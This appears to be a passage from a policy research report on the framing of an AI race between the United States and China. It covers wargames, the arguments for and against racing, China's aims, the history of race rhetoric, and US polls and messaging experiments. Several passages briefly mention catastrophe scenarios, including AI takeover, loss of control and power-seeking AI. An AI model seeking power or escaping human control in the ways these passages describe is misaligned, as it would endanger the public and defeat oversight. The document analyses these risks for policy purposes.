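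RAND has also run exercises for senior officials in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing members of a Cabinet. The crisis involved criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the sessions didn't teach the officials about races, but they do show that people at that level will take part in role-play about AI.

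Role-playing a race doesn't necessarily make officials want to slow down. Many players in Two Moonshots called for more investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's, while those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

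## The case for racing, the case against it, and the effect of race talk

Many real officials, like RAND's more aggressive players, believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They are likely to answer warnings about corner-cutting or war by saying that losing would be worse, so a warning that doesn't address this is unlikely to persuade them.

### Why losing might be worse

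Supporters of racing expect AGI to automate most work, including scientific research, which could let the country that controlled it outgrow its rivals and turn its wealth and technology into military strength. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration made the milder prediction that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits" (quoted by Mollenkamp in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*).

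Who won would then matter a great deal. An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could make censorship and surveillance permanent at home and impose them abroad. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had already used stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and their surveillance. Even a country that didn't care how China was governed would have reason to fear a China that could dictate to it. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. As Transformer describes the plan, the entente would offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies, and they would otherwise face a superior military.

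Supporters of racing also doubt that a rival would stop if asked. American officials have rejected a global pause because they expect authoritarian competitors to ignore it. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

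Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead could make AI safer. A country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead for extra months of safety work, and could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. The Armstrong model supports part of this, since the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. Racing might also reduce safety less than it seems to, because researchers learn a lot from studying the most capable models and can use them as assistants. And if AGI would cure diseases, delaying it would harm people who could have been cured.

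### The case against racing

Three papers challenge this reasoning mostly on its own terms, by asking whether racing would be good for the country that did it. They are *Against racing to AGI*, the paper on the "triple risk" of a race by Rendall and colleagues, which has two of the same authors, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* by the law professor Gilad Abiri. The triple risk is that a country could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. Together, the three papers make the following case:

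1. A lead in AI is likely to be short, so coming first may not bring lasting power.
2. Racing makes disasters more likely, and they would strike the winner too.
3. Rivals are not certain to race, and seeing another country race makes them more likely to.
4. Cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could protect a country from domination at a lower risk.
5. Racing is therefore against a country's own interest.

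Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their version as payoffs for two states. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. They then lower the payoff for both states racing, because of the dangers of a mutual race, and the payoff for racing alone, because the prize is uncertain.

| This state | Its rival | Supporters' view | With the dangers added | With the prize in doubt |
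|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. With the final payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the argument needs more than this ranking to support it.

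It depends on restraint influencing the rival. Suppose the rival would hold back 80% of the time if this state did, but only 50% if this state raced. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average and racing is worth 2. If restraint raised the rival's chance of holding back only to 60%, holding back would be worth 1.8, and racing, still worth 2, would be better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own. If these raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, the game would become a stag hunt, and a state should hold back if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same.

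### How long would a lead last?

Abiri gives evidence that a lead in AI shrinks quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Rivals can learn from published models and research, hire people who know how the leading systems work, or steal the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies can't currently prevent theft by a determined state. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese companies will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and points out that the United States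 couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

A small gap in users' ratings could still become a large gap in power if AI began to speed up its own development. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, reply that the leading country might then lose control of its own systems.

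If leads are short, they also leave less time for safety work. A two-month lead is too short for six months of testing, while a two-year lead would be long enough but would frighten the rival much more. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack before the United States finishes, and then to accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. The plan also requires the American government to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

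Someone who accepts that leads are short might still object that safety rules waste months when every month counts. Abiri doubts that the rules set developers back that much, citing a review that found environmental regulation usually has little effect on competitiveness. That evidence may be relevant to requirements to test models or publish results, but it is much less relevant to limits on training, which slow developers down by design.

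### How much danger would racing add?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe four possible catastrophes besides a takeover by AI with unintended goals. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. The people controlling AGI could misuse it, a rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could overwhelm society, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

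Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions would directly prevent only the takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five catastrophes independently had a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one would be about 23%, and eliminating the risk of a takeover would lower it only to about 19%. Preventing the other four depends on laws, treaties and institutions, and faster computers do little to speed up their development.

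Racing also weakens technical safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether a model is too dangerous to develop further or release, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Abiri argues that rules can leave room for research on dangerous technology. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to assess the risks, and agreed on stricter containment for more dangerous work. Decades of research followed with no documented harm to public health. However, the biologists had less reason to race, because they did not believe that finishing first would let a laboratory dominate the world.

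Rendall and colleagues address the likelihood of loss of control by citing a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This isn't an estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe, because AI that seeks power might not get it.

A supporter of racing can accept that the risk is high and argue that most of it would exist anyway, because the rival is racing. The decision then depends on how much risk a second competitor adds. Suppose a state values winning safely at 1, losing to a safe rival at −1 and disaster at −10. If it stays out and the rival has a 20% chance of causing disaster, its expected payoff is −2.8. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the values of winning and losing cancel out, so its expected payoff is −10 times the chance of disaster. Joining is the better choice unless it raises that chance above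 28%. If disaster is a hundred times as bad as losing, the limit drops to 20.8%, and the state should stay out if joining would add even one percentage point.

People who disagree about racing may therefore agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about how much worse extinction would be than defeat, or about whether a second competitor makes the first more reckless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no real state is in that situation.

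### Is China racing?

China's government wants to lead in AI. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in the most important AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged them to master advanced chips. Abiri also sees the influence of competition in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped a proposed licensing requirement but kept strict controls on political content.

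Wanting to lead in AI is different from trying to reach AGI first. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, but only cautiously. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which it would probably need to do for a serious national attempt at AGI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful technology more than a goal to reach first.

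The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Chinese companies have much less money to spend on it. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Wire China concludes that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI. The United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

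Much of this argument comes from a few people. Rendall, Dung and their colleagues cite the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. But China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks, describe China's priorities similarly. The argument's bigger weakness is that China makes policy in private, so a secret programme might leave little public evidence.

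China could also change course. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI once its importance became obvious, and a country close behind the leader could then catch up quickly. This is a good reason to watch China closely, but a weaker reason to speed up now, because an American sprint is one of the things most likely to convince the Party that AGI is important.

### Could the rivals cooperate instead?

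Countries can start cooperating without first agreeing on a treaty to stop building AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that countries could agree on compulsory safety tests or work together to prevent misuse. Rendall and colleagues think that sharing safety research might succeed even if everything else failed, because no state gains if its rival loses control of an AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

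More ambitious agreements are harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing them, apart from familiar measures such as economic sanctions. If AGI were really likely to bring world domination, even a small breach might be worth the penalty. Better algorithms will also reduce the computing power needed to build dangerous systems, so limits on large data centres would become less effective over time. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control doesn't suit AGI. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

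Deterrence might restrain a country that refused to cooperate. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project nearing superintelligence. Sabotage could begin with covert operations and cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but might also start a war. If companies became good at stopping hackers, missile strikes would be the only option left. The threat also works only if the other side knows which projects will provoke an attack, and in a crisis someone may not know.

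Of the four premises, the claim that leads are short has the best evidence, though all of that evidence dates from before AI could do much to speed up its own development. The claims about China and cooperation are less certain, and they are the ones governments can most easily make false by what they say and do.

### Harm from talk alone

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI as one. They thought the description had some basis in fact, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead. But they warned that race talk could itself encourage corner-cutting and make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their paper and argues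 that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and dialogue less likely.

Race talk can do this because it changes which arguments succeed. People normally judge a proposed safety test by its cost and the accidents it might prevent. Once they believe that their country is in a race, the same test looks like a handicap. Chatham House (2023), a British foreign policy institute, warned that governments might ignore ethical rules altogether if an advantage seemed urgent enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that technologists have used the supposed arms race to discard safety thresholds that the United States established in the nuclear age.

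Opponents used this argument against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents could make this argument whether or not China was trying to reach AGI.

Race talk in the United States also affects people in China. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that if China's leaders take the threat of Western domination seriously, they may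 try to act before it happens. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders faced accusations of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation. *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that the arms race story is harmful in another way, because it draws on anti-Chinese racial rhetoric.

These examples make the argument plausible, but it is hard to know how different things would be if politicians had chosen other words. Andreessen Horowitz would probably have opposed SB 1047 even without the China argument, and Beijing has reasons to distrust Washington that have nothing to do with AI.

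The word "race" can also be inaccurate. CNAS (2021), a Washington defence think tank, compared AI to electricity and computer networks, which have many uses and no finish line, though it thought military competition over AI carried real risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that nobody bases American car policy on winning a "car race" against China. On this view, AI is a race only under special assumptions, such as that it will suddenly accelerate all other technology.

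### How the story spread

At a Senate hearing in 2016, Ted Cruz warned about giving up leadership in AI to China and Russia. American concern grew in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, while answering senators' questions about Facebook's misuse of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

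Defence companies used the same argument to seek a larger military role for AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In 2021 a national commission led by former Google head Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold increase in military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Wang and Schmidt later helped write the proposal for mutual sabotage, so people who promote competition can also fear its consequences.

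The Biden and Trump administrations both described AI as a race, but they used that idea to support different policies. Some of President Biden's senior advisers worried that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently, and they tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Several of President Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. For them, winning meant getting the world to use American technology, so they favoured deregulation and exports. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in support of requests ranging from more data centres to looser copyright rules.

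By 2026 politicians were using the race to justify very different policies. Mollenkamp describes one Republican citing it to argue for environmental waivers for mineral refineries and another citing it to argue for coal. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used it to demand stricter limits on chip sales to China. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman, worried that people kept invoking the race without having a strategy.

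Many people who promoted the story of an AI race stood to gain from it, but that doesn't prove them wrong. Early in their careers as heads of AI companies, Amodei and Altman were writing about the danger of an adversary reaching powerful AI first, and Palladium takes them to be sincere. Their interests are a reason to check their claims about China against independent evidence, which the United States failed to do with claims about Soviet missiles.

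### The missile gap

The supposed Soviet lead in missiles became known as the "missile gap". American experts feared that the Soviet Union could use this lead for blackmail or a surprise attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) explains why the mistake lasted so long. The Army and the Navy disagreed with the alarming estimates, but policymakers sidelined their objections, and the government kept the true figures secret for years.

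Meanwhile, the experts had helped cause a missile build-up that the United States did not need to deter a Soviet first strike. The build-up brought sooner the weapons that leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear policy at RAND and later revealed the true figures in a memoir, came to see his part in the build-up as the greatest mistake of his life.

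The atomic bomb is a less clear-cut example, but it shows that a race can begin with a reasonable fear and still leave everyone worse off. Many of its scientists feared that Germany would build one first, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years. The Bulletin accepts that the Americans were right to go ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. Better intelligence might still have delayed nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could not have built its own so quickly without stealing American secrets.

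Similar mistakes may be easier to make with AI. The Bulletin cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily copying something that doesn't work. The dispute about China is also partly about what its leaders intend, which is harder to establish than how many missiles they have. A sudden concentration of computing power in a government project would be one warning sign.

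Estimates can also be too low. If American officials dismissed a real Chinese programme as another missile gap, they could be caught unprepared. The Bulletin recommends gathering better intelligence and listening to people who disagree with the prevailing view, which is useful whether or not China is racing.

### A dilemma for communicators

People who warn about an AI race and people who want to win one often start from the same claims. Both say that AGI may arrive soon, that it would give whoever controlled it enormous power, and that several competitors are trying to build it. A campaigner who explains this well may convince an official both that the danger is real and that the country should hurry. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei both warned senators that AI could pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years and argued against pausing.

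Avoiding the word "race" would solve only part of the problem. Companies really are competing in ways that tempt them to cut corners, and officials can't do much about a collective action problem that nobody has described to them. It would help to be more precise about which companies are competing and for what, and to explain that China's wish to lead in AI is not evidence of a sprint to superintelligence. Communicators can also stress that an AI beyond anyone's control would endanger the country that built it.

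Even a precise warning could backfire, depending on what the audience already believes. Someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction may ignore that part of the warning and remember only that the winner would be extremely powerful.

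## What the public believes about the race

About 8 in 10 Americans want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Many also want the United States to stay ahead of China. Surveys differ widely on which aim people would put first, largely because pollsters word their questions differently.

### Wanting both caution and the lead

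Labow's figures come from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, on 24–28 September 2026. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown earlier that month, but their appeals don't seem to explain the result, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported figures of 63% and 2% in February.

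About half of the people in the AP-NORC survey said promoting innovation was an extremely or very important aim for government policy, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

Pew Research Center got a similar answer in June 2026, when it asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the country "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called this extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important.

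RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) makes the public sound much keener on the race, concluding that Americans see AI as a contest their country must win. RAND surveyed 2,000 members of its panel in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 37% gave American leadership a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. But 77% of Pew's respondents called leadership at least somewhat important, so the two surveys may have found similar opinions and used different cutoffs to report them.

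RAND also found that men were more likely than women to give high ratings, and that ratings tended to rise with age. People who said they knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND accounted for sex, education and age. But how much people said they knew made no difference to how much they minded China leading. RAND infers that many people want America to lead because they see promise in the technology, while their worry about China reflects their view of China in general. That is plausible, but people who are enthusiastic about technology may both learn more about AI and care more about leading in it.

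Many Americans think their country has already lost the lead. In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. China probably wasn't ahead, since American models still narrowly led on measures such as Chatbot Arena. The belief that China is ahead also doesn't seem to be why people want the United States to lead. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%) but much less likely to rate American leadership as extremely or very important (34% to 54%).

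Most people want both caution and leadership, and none of these questions made them choose between the two. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% thought it important for American AI to be more advanced than other countries'. At least 59% must therefore have held both views.

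### When people have to choose

For a Politico poll, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September 2026, during the public argument about a slowdown. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. Together they make up the 63% who, in Politico's words, saw "a real possibility" of it. Interia's Polish news report *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none.

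*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico passage that described the same people as "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. The Blaze reports that 48% supported a pause to reduce the risks, 31% supported carrying on and 22% didn't know. Its paraphrase of the options doesn't mention other countries, so the 48% may overstate support for a pause that would make the United States lose its lead.

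If we take the figures at face value, at least 15% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI would destroy humanity and still didn't choose a pause. These positions can be consistent. Someone who expects China to continue regardless may think an American pause would hardly reduce the danger, and others may have wanted a milder policy.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, offered respondents milder options. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But slowing down is a smaller sacrifice than accepting second place, because a country can slow down and stay ahead if its rivals slow down too.

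*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey, most voters had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down, so they were choosing caution over something they wanted.

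### What happens when a question names China

The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from a poll that America's New Majority Project conducted in 2024 or earlier. The poll asked people whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or policies that allowed it, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for allowing it rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%.

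The same people answered both times, so differences between samples can't explain the change. But they had just heard one side's best argument, with no reminder of the dangers of rushing, and some may have guessed the purpose of the question. Half of them still wanted limits.

Two Fox News polls suggest that naming China can also make no difference to the overall split. The same two firms ran both polls, using the same methods and about 1,000 registered voters each time. In December 2025, about 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In May 2026, when the choice was between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, the split was 80% to 19% (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*,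 2026).

The total held steady, but which age group was more cautious changed with the question. In May, voters aged 65 and over were the most protective, with 88% putting the public interest first, compared with 66% of those under 30. When the alternative was staying ahead of China, older voters were more inclined than younger ones to forge ahead. This fits Pew's finding that 56% of people aged 65 and over, but only 26% of those under 30, think it is extremely or very important to lead. Older Americans seem to want both stricter rules and first place, so their answers depend more on which of the two a question brings to mind.

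Answers also depend on where a question mentions a threat. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or regulating them so strictly that "countries like China" might take the lead. More voters chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, but only by 43% to 33%, with 23% unsure. In June, AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) asked a similar question and found a much larger margin, 69% to 19%, in favor of safety reviews. Its question mentioned the wish to "stay ahead of foreign competitors" only in the introduction, while the option for safety reviews listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

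| Survey | Rival in the question | Caution or rules | Speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | None | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | China | 50% | 33% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | None | 80% | 19% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | "Countries like China" | About 80% | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "Foreign competitors", in the introduction only | 69% | 19% |
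| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | "Countries like China", as a cost of regulation | 43% | 33% |

Answers can also vary this much for reasons other than whether the question mentions China. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions put to the same 1,007 likely voters. Part of that range reflects real differences between the policies. Even so, someone who wants to show that the public supports or opposes a slowdown can usually find a poll to quote. The cautious answer led on every question in the table, but its lead ranged from 10 to about 60 percentage points.

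### Where the parties differ

Democrats and Republicans are closest on whether the government should check AI for dangers and furthest apart on questions about other countries or the pace of development. The table gives the percentage of each party that agreed or, for the Politico poll, the percentage of people who voted for Kamala Harris and for Donald Trump in 2024.

| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
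|---|---|---|
| The government should formally review advanced models before release (AI Policy Institute) | 64% | 66% |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Politico) | 72% | 61% |
| AI development should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| American leadership is extremely or very important (Pew) | 34% | 54% |
| The United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (Fox News, May 2026) | About 60% | About 40% |

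Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to carry on. Trump voters were more evenly split, favouring a pause by 44% to 40%. In the whole sample, 22% didn't know, compared with 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters, so people who voted for neither candidate must have been unsure more often than either group.

Mentioning China doesn't reliably push Republicans to favor speed. Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats still thought limited regulation was the bigger risk when the question presented China taking the lead as a downside of strict rules. The survey included only a few hundred people from each party, so the six-point gap between them could be due to chance.

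Americans are more sceptical about working with other countries. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an international agreement limiting AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A politician who proposed a mutual slowdown would have to explain how anyone could check that China and the companies were complying.

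All of these surveys were of Americans, so they can't show whether people in China are more afraid of AI or of falling behind, or whether people in Europe would want their governments to join a slowdown. They also don't show how much the Chinese government would care what its public thought.

### How firmly people hold these views

People who think AI is developing too fast may rarely think about it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last when respondents said which of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate and a target of the AI industry. The low ranking is more believable because his organisation is unlikely to have hoped for it.

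A sponsored poll deserves more suspicion when its result suits the sponsor. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, writers and musicians whose work AI threatens. The poll's headline finding also compares how popular two separate ideas are, which isn't the same as asking people to give one up for the other.

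The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, which gives some idea of how stable opinions are. The two sets of answers about AI's overall effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. So people's views are not random, but many people changed their answers.

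Annenberg asked about competition with China only once, in February and March, when 43% expected AI to have a negative effect on it, 5% expected a positive one and 30% weren't sure. The meaning of "a negative effect" is unclear here. Some people may have feared that the United States would lose, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

AI can affect votes for reasons that have little to do with the race. In the November 2026 elections, large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Annenberg had already found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Blocking a data centre might slow AI development, but the voters who wanted it blocked may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

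Polls make it hard to tell whether people would accept the drawbacks of slower AI development. Respondents can support rules "even if" they slow development without giving anything up. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it, but the statement mentioned no drawback. Support might fall if a slowdown meant smaller pensions, later medical treatments or a visible Chinese lead, and it might rise after a serious accident.

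## Which messages convey the danger

Finding out what changes people's minds about AI takes an experiment, because polls only record what people think. Researchers usually show different messages to randomly chosen groups, show another group nothing, and compare their answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

A message about an AI race can aim to make people more worried about AI, to explain how competition pushes companies and governments into risks they would rather avoid, or to win support for a remedy such as safety tests or a treaty. Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the others. For instance, someone can support safety tests without ever having thought about a race. Researchers have mostly measured worry and support, and have rarely checked whether people understood how a race works.

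### An arms race experiment from 2019

In January 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the experiment closest to this subject. They divided 2,000 American adults into four groups of about 500. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* presents the results, and the Center's *Appendix B* has the messages and answers in full.

Everyone first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. The control group read nothing more. The others read one of three continuations:

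- The nationalist message argued that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked government memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't fully understand or control, which could lead to automated escalation with nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
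- The common-humanity message gave the same warning word for word but ended with Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but could also do good for the world.

People then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

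| Message | Agreed with investing | Disagreed with investing | Agreed with cooperating | Disagreed with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and only on investing. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average answer fell from about 0.6 to about 0.4, a twentieth of the scale's length. The chapter describes this as a 27% decrease in agreement, but the figure is a percentage of the average score, not of people. Support for cooperating hardly changed.

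Even this effect may be a fluke. A rough calculation from the published answers suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. But the experiment included six comparisons, so the probability of at least one such gap arising by chance was roughly 1 in 10.

If the effect is real, the description of the danger can't fully explain it, because the common-humanity message contained the same description and had no effect. Musk blamed competition between nations, while Hawking spoke about AI in general and ended on a hopeful note. Either difference could matter, as could people's opinions of the two men.

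The messages may have had so little effect partly because everyone, including the control group, had just read about an arms race. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether talk of a race makes people keener to race. It shows only that adding a nationalist argument to such talk didn't make them keener.

Another reason is that many people saw no conflict between the two policies. The Center's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05 between the answers to the two statements, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. Among people who had read the war-risks message, it was −0.12, which is still weak. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that communicators need to explain that building up military AI makes cooperation with China less likely. They suggested trying opinion articles or videos but didn't test any.

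The experiment was published almost four years before ChatGPT, and it was about military AI, not a race to AGI. Nobody seems to have published a large replication since 2025, although the original data and code are public.

Researchers have run large experiments on other AI subjects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and the economy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages on 2,142 Americans and found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI. Messages from opponents of caution will therefore probably work too.
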